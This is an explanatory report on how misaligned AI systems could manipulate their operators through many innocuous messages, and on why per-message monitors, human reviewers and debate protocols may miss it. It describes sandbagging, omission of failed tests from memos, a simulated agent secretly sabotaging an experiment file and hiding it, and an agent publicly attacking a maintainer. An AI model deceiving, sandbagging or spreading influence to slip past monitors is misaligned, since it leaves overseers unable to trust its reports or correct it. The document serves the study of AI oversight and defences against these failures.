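# Manipulation of AI operators across many messages, and the limits of checking each message alone

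## Operators, monitors and manipulation in small steps

Diffuse manipulation is one way an AI system could mislead the people who build and run it, using many messages, none of which looks wrong when read alone. The problem arises mainly inside AI companies, which now give much of their own research and engineering to AI systems and act on the systems' reports. To catch misleading messages, a company can have a second AI model read what the first one writes and pass the most suspicious messages to a person. This is a sensible way to look for a single blatant message, but diffuse manipulation may not include one.

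### The operators and their decisions

An operator is a person who develops, runs or supervises an AI system and acts on what it tells them. Examples are an engineer who asks an AI assistant why a training run crashed and a manager who reads an AI-written summary before approving a release. Much of the concern is about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, often with nobody watching each step. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), by April the company was using its model Claude Mythos Preview in research, model training, security and the safeguards on deployed models. By August Anthropic thought that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet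 twice as fast, according to a news report on the website of Webull, a brokerage.

Some decisions that depend on these systems are small. Anthropic gives "what's causing this bug?" as an example of a question on which the model's judgement carries significant weight by default. The answer decides what someone does that afternoon, and it would be odd to ask for a second opinion. Other decisions are larger, such as which experiment to run next, whether a safeguard is needed, or whether a model is ready for release. People debate these in meetings, but they rely on summaries, and the same AI system may have written the summary, run the experiments behind it and suggested which experiments to run.

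A person still makes the final decision in all of these cases. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the source of the danger, because a system that cannot switch off a safeguard itself may be able to persuade someone to do it. Human review can also reduce the danger. As of April 2026, Anthropic did not trust Claude with any critical part of its research unless people also checked what it produced and validated the important results. The company expected that to change as models became more reliable.

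### Manipulation and honest advice

Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or bypassing their judgement rather than by giving them good reasons. Suppose an assistant points out that a planned safety test cannot distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one, and the team drops the test. If the criticism is right and the assistant has told the team everything relevant, this is honest persuasion, and the team is better off. If the assistant had also found an easy way to repair the test but left it out, the team dropped the test for reasons that would not have held up had it known about the repair. The team could have read exactly the same message in both cases.

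To be useful, an adviser has to leave some things out and emphasize others. Whether advice is manipulative therefore often depends on what the system found but left out, or on why it stressed one consideration over another, and a reader cannot see either from the message. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that attempts at persuasion or at deception by omission may therefore look just like helpful assistance.

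Ordinary errors also make manipulation harder to detect. Anthropic says its staff are familiar with Mythos Preview's habits of overclaiming research results and of making simple mistakes that make a safety measure look less promising than it is. A system trying to steer its operators away from that measure could make the same mistakes. One such message is very weak evidence of manipulation, because honest systems send them too.

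Dassanayake and colleagues sort the methods open to a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users, into three categories:

- Incentives change what the employee stands to gain or lose, through a bribe, say, or through blackmail.
- Persuasion changes what the employee believes or values. It is rational when it appeals to reasons that are valid at least on the surface, and non-rational when it exploits social, emotional or cognitive biases.
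- Deception leads the employee to a false belief. Explicit deception does this with a false statement. Implicit deception does it by omission: the system leaves out the evidence that points the other way.

The categories often mix in practice, and they cover more than the definition of manipulation given above. A threat need not mislead anybody, but it does bypass judgement, since an engineer who gives in to blackmail has not concluded that the safeguard was unnecessary. Rational persuasion fits the list awkwardly, because a sound argument given in full is not manipulation, even when a misaligned system makes it. The worrying arguments are sound as far as they go but leave out inconvenient evidence.

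Incentives also fit badly with small steps, because the employee has to understand at some point what is on offer. Coercion can be easy to notice too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published an article attacking the maintainer personally to force a change of mind, and its purpose was clear to anyone who read it. Persuasion and omission are much easier to divide into small steps.

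### How companies screen messages

An AI system can write far more than its operators can check, so another AI model, called the monitor, usually reads its messages first. The monitor gives each message or conversation a suspicion score, with higher numbers for more suspicious ones. Human reviewers start with the highest-scoring messages, decide whether anything is wrong, and stop when they have used up their audit budget, which is the number of messages or hours of work they can examine in a given period. No human checks the remaining messages, except perhaps their recipients, unless someone later complains about one or finds it by chance.

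In April 2026, Anthropic's monitors ran on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and flagged about 1% of the internal traffic they read. A second automatic stage then removed common kinds of false alarm and picked out the most concerning actions. Finally, researchers read roughly 50 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) a week. The pipeline ran after the agent had acted, so it could reveal damage but not block it. The company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

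OpenAI runs something similar on its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to people for review. Many of these alerts came from staff testing the monitor.

Dassanayake and colleagues expect a monitor's success to depend on the tactic it is looking for. It should do best against bribes and threats, because the system usually has to state them. Appeals to bias are harder to flag but leave some trace in the wording. Rational persuasion is very hard to flag, since operators want clear and well-structured reasoning from an assistant, though a monitor might still notice that the system presents only one side or sounds surer than the evidence allows. Deception is perhaps the hardest. A standard monitor reads what the system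 writes but cannot question it, so it will miss a false claim unless it already has the true answer, and to catch an omission it has to notice that something is missing. These expectations, from 2025, were based on reasoning, and the paper included no experiment to test them.

Anthropic also expects monitoring of research to work less well where a model suggests hypotheses and interprets results than where it writes code. This weakness matters because operators use those hypotheses and interpretations to decide which experiment to run next.

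### Diffuse and concentrated

A concentrated act is a single harmful message or action that is incriminating once someone examines it. Diffuse manipulation works through many messages, each of which is only weak evidence of bad intent. The distinction between diffuse and concentrated threats comes from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems.

Anthropic makes nearly the same distinction when it considers how a model could undermine safety research. The diffuse kind is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, such as by writing buggy code, suggesting unpromising research directions, or giving false conclusions on questions where people tend to trust the model. Each instance could be very simple. The targeted kind is a small number of well-chosen actions, such as tampering with a few experiments to reverse their results. These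 would look fairly clearly wrong to anyone who saw them, and the risk is that nobody sees them. Anthropic considers its monitoring weaker against the diffuse kind.

A simulation by Lynch and colleagues is a good example of concentrated manipulation. They placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional AI laboratory as a research agent that had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. In one run, the agent replaced a file that the experiment depended on with a file of zeros, so training ran for three hours without the intended change. It then posted a status update that reported a successful run with stable training figures and omitted the swap. When the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file, the agent admitted what it had done. Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario. The researchers were looking for failures and tuned the scenario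 partly against this model, so the rate doesn't indicate how often this would happen in normal use.

The status update was deception by omission, the category that Dassanayake and colleagues consider hardest to flag. But the case as a whole was concentrated, because one look at the file or one pointed question was enough to settle it. The type of deception a system uses is separate from how thinly it spreads that deception across messages.

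Manipulation can be diffuse, concentrated or somewhere in between, as with four slanted experiment reports in three months. The more a careful reviewer would learn from a single message, the more concentrated the case is. The difficulty with a concentrated act is getting the right message to a reviewer, whereas a reviewer can carefully read a relevant message from a diffuse case and correctly conclude that little is wrong with it.

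Spreading manipulation across many messages also has a disadvantage for the system, because it leaves a longer record. Anthropic reasons that a model would have to produce small failures very often to do serious damage, and that staff would investigate if those failures were more frequent or more severe than expected from its record on other work.

### Two invented examples

Both of the following cases are made up.

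A team is preparing a model for use inside its company, with help from an AI assistant on the planning. One condition for going ahead is that the model passes a test of whether it hides its own mistakes. In the first week the team lead asks whether the model has passed, and the assistant truthfully replies that two of the test's ten parts are unfinished and will take four more days. In the second week it mentions, also truthfully, that the unfinished parts overlap somewhat with the finished ones. In the third week it drafts the project plan and lists the test under "schedule risks", along with a late hardware delivery and a holiday. In the fourth week it drafts a meeting agenda with an item on the cost of waiting. At the meeting the lead asks whether the test is worth the delay, and the assistant supplies a table of costs and benefits.

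Over the month, the question changed from whether the test had passed to whether it was worth the delay. A sensible human project manager could have written any of the assistant's messages, and the test might indeed not be worth a four-day delay. The case looks like manipulation because the team never separately considered whether to turn the test from a condition into a trade-off.

In the second case, a researcher has an AI system run eight tests of a new safeguard each week and write a memo on the results. Each week the safeguard fails one test, and the system leaves that test out of the memo with a plausible excuse, such as a small sample or a later change in settings. After six weeks, the memos have reported 42 tests and no failures, while the full record holds 48 tests and six failures. The researcher believes the safeguard has never failed, but one that fails one time in eight may well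 be unfit for use. A monitor that sees only the memos would find nothing to object to. Even if it could compare a single memo with the logs, it would find only one missing test, which looks like ordinary editing.

Dassanayake and colleagues sketch a longer version of the first case, in which a system earns trust through useful work on safety and later points to that record when staff hesitate to relax a control. They worry that a company would find it much harder to reverse a change in what a team regards as normal than to patch a technical flaw.

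### Whether it has happened

No one has established a case of an AI system manipulating its own developers in this way over a long period. The matplotlib incident was real, but it was a single open act against an outsider. Gemini's sabotage took place in a simulation. In five months of monitoring, OpenAI found no real conversation that reached its highest severity level, which it reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

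That record is reassuring about concentrated acts but less so about diffuse ones, because a search for the most alarming conversations could find nothing even if slow influence was happening. When Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in July 2025, nobody had tested whether a leading model could pursue a goal of its own by manipulating people in a realistic workplace. They thought the models of the time probably could not sustain a campaign, but models have become much more capable since. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, though all the models it tested could, when prompted, reliably tell the test scenarios from real use.

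## How small influences add up in the people who read them

The evidence on how slow influence affects readers comes from studies of people outside AI companies, mostly members of the public who discussed politics with a chatbot or wrote a short essay with an assistant's help. Several of the experiments measure persuasion of any kind, honest or not, rather than manipulation. They are still useful to someone setting up monitoring, because they suggest how far ordinary-looking text can shift a person's views, how long the change lasts and whether the person notices.

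### A conversation against a single message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

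Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead of talking to it. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than reading its message did, a gain of 41%. For the larger GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that a message moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10, so the message alone produced most of the conversation's effect. The extra points might come from the back-and-forth, since the model can answer a person's actual objection, or from volume, since seven turns probably hold more material than 200 words, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

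A month after the first experiment, the researchers contacted participants again and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a nine-minute conversation with GPT-4o remained.

How repeated effects combine is more of a guess, because nobody in these experiments received a nudge every week for months. If 40% of any change survives a month and the change fades at a steady rate, about 81% survives a week. A weekly nudge of one point would then build up to about 5 points and stay there, because by that stage a week's fading would cancel the new nudge. With no fading, the same nudges would add up to 26 points in half a year. The true figure could be lower than 5 if people tire of hearing the same case, or higher if each nudge changes how they read the next one.

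The fading may also matter less for an operator than for a voter in a survey, because the influence has to last only until the operator makes a decision. A team persuaded to drop a safety test will already have dropped it by the time any doubts return the following month.

The chatbots persuaded people mostly with information. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each conversation, and the instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as moral reframing, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared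 with fewer than 10 under the other strategies.

A monitor can't easily flag a message for stating facts, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A monitor that can check claims against logs or published sources might catch the inaccurate ones, though it would still miss omissions.

The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2025 and are well behind the ones companies use now. Across all the models, the effect grew by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training. Later training mattered at least as much. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Current models may well be more persuasive, but this trend is not enough to estimate by how much.

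### Many small suggestions

Writing assistants are a closer example of diffuse influence, because they suggest a few words at a time instead of presenting an argument. The writer accepts or ignores each suggestion.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and others had an assistant that the researchers had set to lean for or against social media. Afterwards everyone took a survey of their own attitudes, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. People with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to give the same opinion in the survey.

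The survey result is the more important of the two, because someone in a hurry might accept a suggested sentence without believing it. The text would then be slanted even though the writer's opinion hadn't changed.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the idea on weightier subjects in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). They ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 people and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing in education and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes, surveyed afterwards, again moved toward the AI's position.

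The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the scale's range. That figure comes from a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, which also reports that attitudes moved even when people did not accept the suggested text. If so, a log of only the suggestions an operator accepted would understate the influence on that operator, and a monitor would need to see all the suggestions the operator saw.

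Most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and did not notice the slant or the change in their own views. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University who also worked on the 2023 experiment, called it "the subtlest of manipulations" in an interview with Science News. The researchers warned some participants about possible AI bias or misinformation, but according to Particle.news this did not meaningfully reduce the effect. A company that reminds its staff that the assistant can be biased should probably not count the reminder as a safeguard, because staff will be on their guard but still won't know which way the assistant leans or by how much.

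Influences can be even smaller. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces were more sad or more happy overall. They first did this alone for 150 trials, and a small initial bias disappeared after the first few dozen. They then did 300 trials with an AI whose answers were biased. On each trial, they answered, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They did so on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed. Working with the biased AI made their own judgements more biased.

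In this experiment, the AI chose between two options and gave no reasons. Any one of its wrong answers could have been an ordinary error. The bias was visible only across many answers, where the errors leaned in one direction. Judging faces is very different from making a decision about a safeguard, but this is the clearest experimental case here of many weak influences changing how people judge for themselves.

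### Manipulative wording and actual influence

A monitor can look for manipulative wording, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. This would work best if the messages with the most manipulative wording were also the ones that changed people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they are. The Google DeepMind team tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

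Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They might rate a policy, divide an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or choose between two invented food supplements. About a third of them then read a set of cards that favored one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or make up facts. Afterwards participants gave their view again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment.

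The researchers measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, disparaging other people, false promises and false urgency. A second AI model counted these replies, but only in the public policy conversations, because the researchers had checked its accuracy only there. Efficacy is how much people change. The researchers compared the odds that someone changed their view, or acted on it, after talking to the model with the odds for people who had read the cards. Efficacy therefore includes the effect of any honest persuasion in the conversation.

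The instruction to manipulate greatly increased propensity, with manipulative cues appearing in 30.3% of replies with it and 8.8% without it. The additional cues did not detectably increase efficacy in public policy, the one field where both measures exist. Each version of the model beat the cards on three of the four outcomes there, and the versions did not differ significantly from each other.

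The finance results were similar, except that the version with manipulative instructions did better at strengthening existing views or winning over the undecided. Oddly, in health, manipulative instructions made people more likely to switch sides, while the model without them was worse than the cards at strengthening a view. This may be partly because the health cards, which the researchers presented as focus group reviews, were unusually convincing.

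Individual cues did not consistently predict success either. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was promoting, while disparaging others or making people doubt their surroundings was associated with more change in belief. These correlations are exploratory and not corrected for the number of comparisons. They don't show that guilt backfires, because the model may have tried it mainly on people who were already resisting.

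For diffuse manipulation, the version without manipulative instructions is the greater concern. It had a hidden goal, more than 90% of its replies contained none of the eight cues, and on public policy it influenced people about as much as the version instructed to manipulate them. A monitor that scores messages by such cues would rate it as much less manipulative and might pass most of its replies. Counting cues is still worthwhile, because manipulative wording is a fault even when it doesn't work, but a falling count does not show that operators are being influenced less.

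Akbulut and colleagues also found that results from one place or subject often did not hold in another. Of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK or US, 22 showed a significant difference. The study covered three subjects, not including advice about AI research, and results in one did not reliably predict results in the others.

### Whether people miss slow change

People often say that gradual change escapes notice. A well-known experiment supports this for misconduct, but it has not held up.

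Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed 76 people photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies. Participants had to approve or reject someone else's estimate of the amount. They earned 4% of any estimate they approved, so higher estimates paid more. But one time in ten the estimate was checked, and anyone who had approved one that was more than 10% off lost $5. For half the participants, the estimates stayed close to $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14.

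From then on both groups saw identical estimates. Those who had watched the slow climb approved 52% of them, and those who had seen the jump approved 24%. In a second study, with 74 people, the figures were 43% and 12%. Those participants were then paid to estimate accurately themselves, and their own estimates averaged $11.14 after the slow climb and $10.23 after the jump. The climb may therefore have changed how much money they saw in the jar as well as what they were willing to approve. Gino and Bazerman suggested that people judge each new case against the last few, so a small step from an accepted case seems acceptable too.

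In February 2025 Max Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper, having lost faith in its claims. He wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers describe the data behind papers they wrote with Francesca Gino, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study and that it did not confirm the original result. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper and that Bazerman never had the raw data. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a catalogue of attempts to repeat published findings, lists one replication of the paper, which failed.

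The 52% and 24% figures should therefore not influence the design of a monitoring system. The failed replication doesn't prove that people notice slow change, and it remains plausible that they miss it. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which gradual change made it easier for people to slide from occasional to continuous cheating. But those experiments concern people's own conduct, and someone who profits from cheating has a motive not to look too closely. An operator who reads slanted reports usually has no such motive.

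Small steps can be a problem even if gradual change has no special psychological effect. In the invented example of the test that became a schedule risk, no single message gave the team lead a reason to object. To notice the drift, the lead would have had to remember in week four how the team had worded the question in week one, and busy people forget such things.

### Conversations outside the laboratory

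In the persuasion experiments, the researchers gave the AI a side to take. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead studied ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. A Claude model rated each conversation on a four-level scale for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs about the world, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that go against their values. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ones.

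Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate potential was more common. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

False beliefs mostly grew when a user brought a suspicion or a flattering idea, the AI confirmed it, and the user built on the answer and returned for more. The AI rarely invented them outright. Most groups of conversations with this problem got worse as they went on, often over dozens of exchanges. Conversations in which people handed over moral judgements or practical decisions were steadier, and users kept asking for the same sort of ruling.

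Users tended to like these conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those where the transcript suggested that the user had actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where there were signs that someone had acted or judged against their own values, and those conversations often included some expression of regret.

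Satisfaction scores and complaints are poor ways to detect influence on beliefs. An operator who has come to believe something false has no reason to give the conversation a low rating, and may remember it as having cleared up their confusion.

As far as anyone can tell, the model was not manipulating users. They wanted agreement, and a model trained partly on what people like could supply it without any hidden aim. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training according to what people tend to prefer. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, so this part of training gave little protection.

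The researchers argue that small distortions compound as people act on them and end up in situations that the distortions helped to create. They could not observe this happening, because privacy restrictions meant they had to study each conversation alone. The low rate they found in software development is also weak evidence that slow influence on staff is rare there. An early filter removed purely technical exchanges, and the ratings then focused on things like delusions and surrendered moral judgement. The study would probably not have detected an assistant that left one failed test out of each weekly memo.

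### From the public to expert staff

The people studied were almost all members of the public: online recruits, students or users of consumer chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) included experts, but they competed with the AI to persuade other people. No experiment here followed professional staff who worked with an AI system for months and knew it might be unreliable.

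Employees at AI companies could well be harder to mislead. An engineer who doubts a claim can open the logs or run the experiment again, which nobody could do during a nine-minute chat about politics. Employees also know from experience how their systems tend to fail, and this may protect them better than the warnings in the autocomplete experiments protected participants. And they work with colleagues who disagree with them.

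But operators are also exposed in ways that the participants were not. They use the system all day, and most of what it tells them is correct, so they come to trust it for good reasons. Someone asked about the death penalty usually has an opinion already, but an engineer who asks why a training run crashed may have none, and the assistant may be the only one who has read the logs. The engineer could check them, but few people do that for every answer, since they use the assistant largely to avoid that work.

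Expertise probably helps most against false claims and weak arguments and least against omissions, though this is a guess. An expert can know a field well and still not realize that a memo leaves out a sixth failed test. Experiments on how often expert reviewers find errors in research come closer to the operator's situation, but a reviewer who can find the flaw in a paper may still be slow to notice that an assistant has been steering the choice of tests for two months.

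## Flawed research arguments and how often reviewers catch them

Much of what an operator reads from an AI system is research, such as an analysis of an experiment, a summary of earlier papers or a recommendation about what to try next. Such a message can persuade a competent reader and still be wrong. Journals have tested how many errors their reviewers find, and more recent experiments have tested reviewers on research that AI systems wrote. Reviewers miss many errors in both kinds of test, especially when they see only the finished write-up.

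### Why flawed research is hard to score

AI systems make many honest mistakes in research. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation by Beel and colleagues of The AI Scientist, a Sakana system that takes a project from idea to manuscript. Five of the system's twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. At that rate, a monitor that treated every wrong number as a sign of manipulation would often raise false alarms.

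A report can also mislead when every sentence is true. Suppose an assistant summarizes five papers on a monitoring method. It describes each one accurately and opens with three in which the method failed, but those three tested it on models much weaker than the company's own. Someone who checks the summary line by line will find no errors.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), ran into this problem while testing debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two sides argue for different answers and a less expert person judges. A dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims that together gave a false impression, and the rules made the opponent attack one claim at a time. Their remedy was to let the opponent separately dispute whether the claims supported the answer. A reviewer of an AI system's report can likewise grant all the facts and then ask whether the recommendation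 follows.

The hardest flaw for a reviewer to see is an experiment the system did not try. For example, a team might ask an assistant whether a safeguard is worth developing. The assistant tries two settings, both fail, and it recommends dropping the idea, although a third setting would have worked. Its report accurately describes everything it did, so a reviewer can find the flaw only by thinking of the third setting independently. Even then, the assistant could reasonably say it ran out of time. The omission could be due to sandbagging or an ordinary lack of imagination.

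### Errors that nobody can locate

Debate was supposed to let a person judge arguments too long to read. One side breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks the one it thinks is wrong, and they repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. This only works if the honest side can tell which of the smaller claims is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems this way and found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step fails, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater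 vouches for and the other doubts, and has no good way to tell whether it is sound.

Prime numbers provide a simple example. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Someone who insists that the number is prime can split the claim into two halves, that it has no factor below some value and that it has none above it. The test proves that at least one half is false, but identifying which half requires knowing roughly where a factor lies, which is far harder. Although honest and dishonest arguments looked alike in their physics debates, Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because here the two look so different.

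Long arguments make this worse. Suppose an analysis has 100 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that the whole analysis is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The conclusion is probably wrong, but a reviewer who checks only one step will almost certainly find that step sound.

Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure of each step in a 100-step argument, and errors in the steps are independent. If the reviewer checks ten steps without making any mistakes and finds them all correct, the chance that the whole argument is right rises by about four percentage points, to about 40%. To reach 90%, the reviewer would have to check 90 of the steps or start out about 99.9% sure of every step. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single small claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably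 too much to expect.

Some long arguments can contain several flaws and still support their conclusions. If 40 of 60 studies support a conclusion, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to check, or if only a large number of flaws could overturn it. They also thought that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

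An operator can apply this without running any debates. A recommendation at the end of a long chain of reasoning deserves much less confidence than its individual steps suggest, even if the system that wrote it is honest, so it is worth asking for other evidence that does not depend on the same steps.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the error. The debate goes as follows:

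1. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. A second system, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge a small claim directly.

The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the direction of that error correctly, and loses points if it didn't. The estimator's score is the reverse. Before the last round, scoring involves no person and compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the one implied by its new probabilities for the claim's parts. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first guess.

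A simplified one-round debate shows why this helps. The debate is about a 100-step argument with one wrong step that neither system can locate, and the estimator gives every step a 99% probability of being correct. If the prover picks a step and says 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 points in the other, for an average of zero. Saying 99% is too high also averages zero. The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding the error, even though the estimator never finds it.

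But the same argument creates a problem for an honest prover. Suppose all 100 steps are right and the prover knows it. The estimator can still give each step 99%, which implies only a 37% chance that the conclusion is true. The prover can pick any step and correctly say that 99% is too low, but it earns only 0.01 points. The estimator loses almost nothing for badly underrating a sound argument, because it spread its doubt across all 100 steps.

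Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need an assumption called stability. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For the majority of 60 studies, ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error at each step makes the conclusion wrong every time if the errors never coincide.

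They also assume that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument. Under these two assumptions, they prove that an honest prover is guaranteed a minimum average score, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average score close to what its correct answers alone would earn, without using much more computing power. If training settles into a state where neither side can do noticeably better, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly.

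The guarantee against dishonest provers holds even when an argument is unstable. However, if an honest prover's only available argument for a true answer is unstable, the system will reject it. This is safer than accepting false answers, but it could rule out a lot of useful reasoning, including some mathematical proofs.

The result is also some way from a working tool. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure for building one requires the correct answers, so it can't be used in practice. Training gets slower as arguments get deeper because the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows as ρ raised to the number of levels, which is roughly a thousand when ρ is 4 and there are five levels. The guarantee covers the average over many questions rather than each one, and it relies on people judging the smallest claims well. An early version of the main theorem contained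 an error in the definition of stability, which a later revision fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

Debate has another gap when influence is slow, because it can only help settle questions that somebody has asked. The team whose safety test came to be called a "schedule risk" never asked whether to drop the test as a condition.

### How many errors human reviewers find

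The best-known evidence on human reviewers comes from medical journals. In an experiment published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues added nine major errors to each of three reports of randomized trials and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors per report, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives averages of 2.58 to 3.0 across the three reports, with more than 400 reviewers for each. A typical reviewer therefore missed about two-thirds of the errors.

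This figure may slightly understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found two fatal problems might recommend rejection and stop writing. Using several reviewers should help. If each independently found a third of the errors, three together would find about 70%. In practice they would probably find fewer, because the errors one reviewer finds tend to be the obvious ones that the others find too.

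Training reviewers seems to do little. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied a lot between trials. In the one trial that recorded reviewing time, reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper.

Reviewers may catch more flaws when given a more specific task. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers caught only a fifth of the places where trial reports omitted required information. But in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers with training and an online checklist were better at spotting inadequate reporting than the journals' usual process. A checklist can prompt reviewers to look for missing information, which few people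 do unprompted, but it can only cover omissions that somebody has thought of in advance.

Schroter and colleagues inserted errors into the papers themselves, where a careful reader had a chance of seeing them. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of omissions like those in the weekly safeguard memos.

### AI reviewers and invented results

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would catch papers that reported experiments nobody had run. GPT-5 wrote the papers, and three older OpenAI models reviewed them. To set a realistic acceptance threshold, the researchers first had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and compared the scores with the conference's decisions.

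The AI reviewers accepted up to 82.0% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had written them. They often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. Asking them to look for fabrication helped only slightly, and their detection accuracy was barely better than chance.

Newer models may well be more skeptical, but the split between comments and scores suggests that a monitor that passes on only a number can leave out concerns in its written comments. A company could instead have a person review every message for which those comments include an integrity concern, whatever the score.

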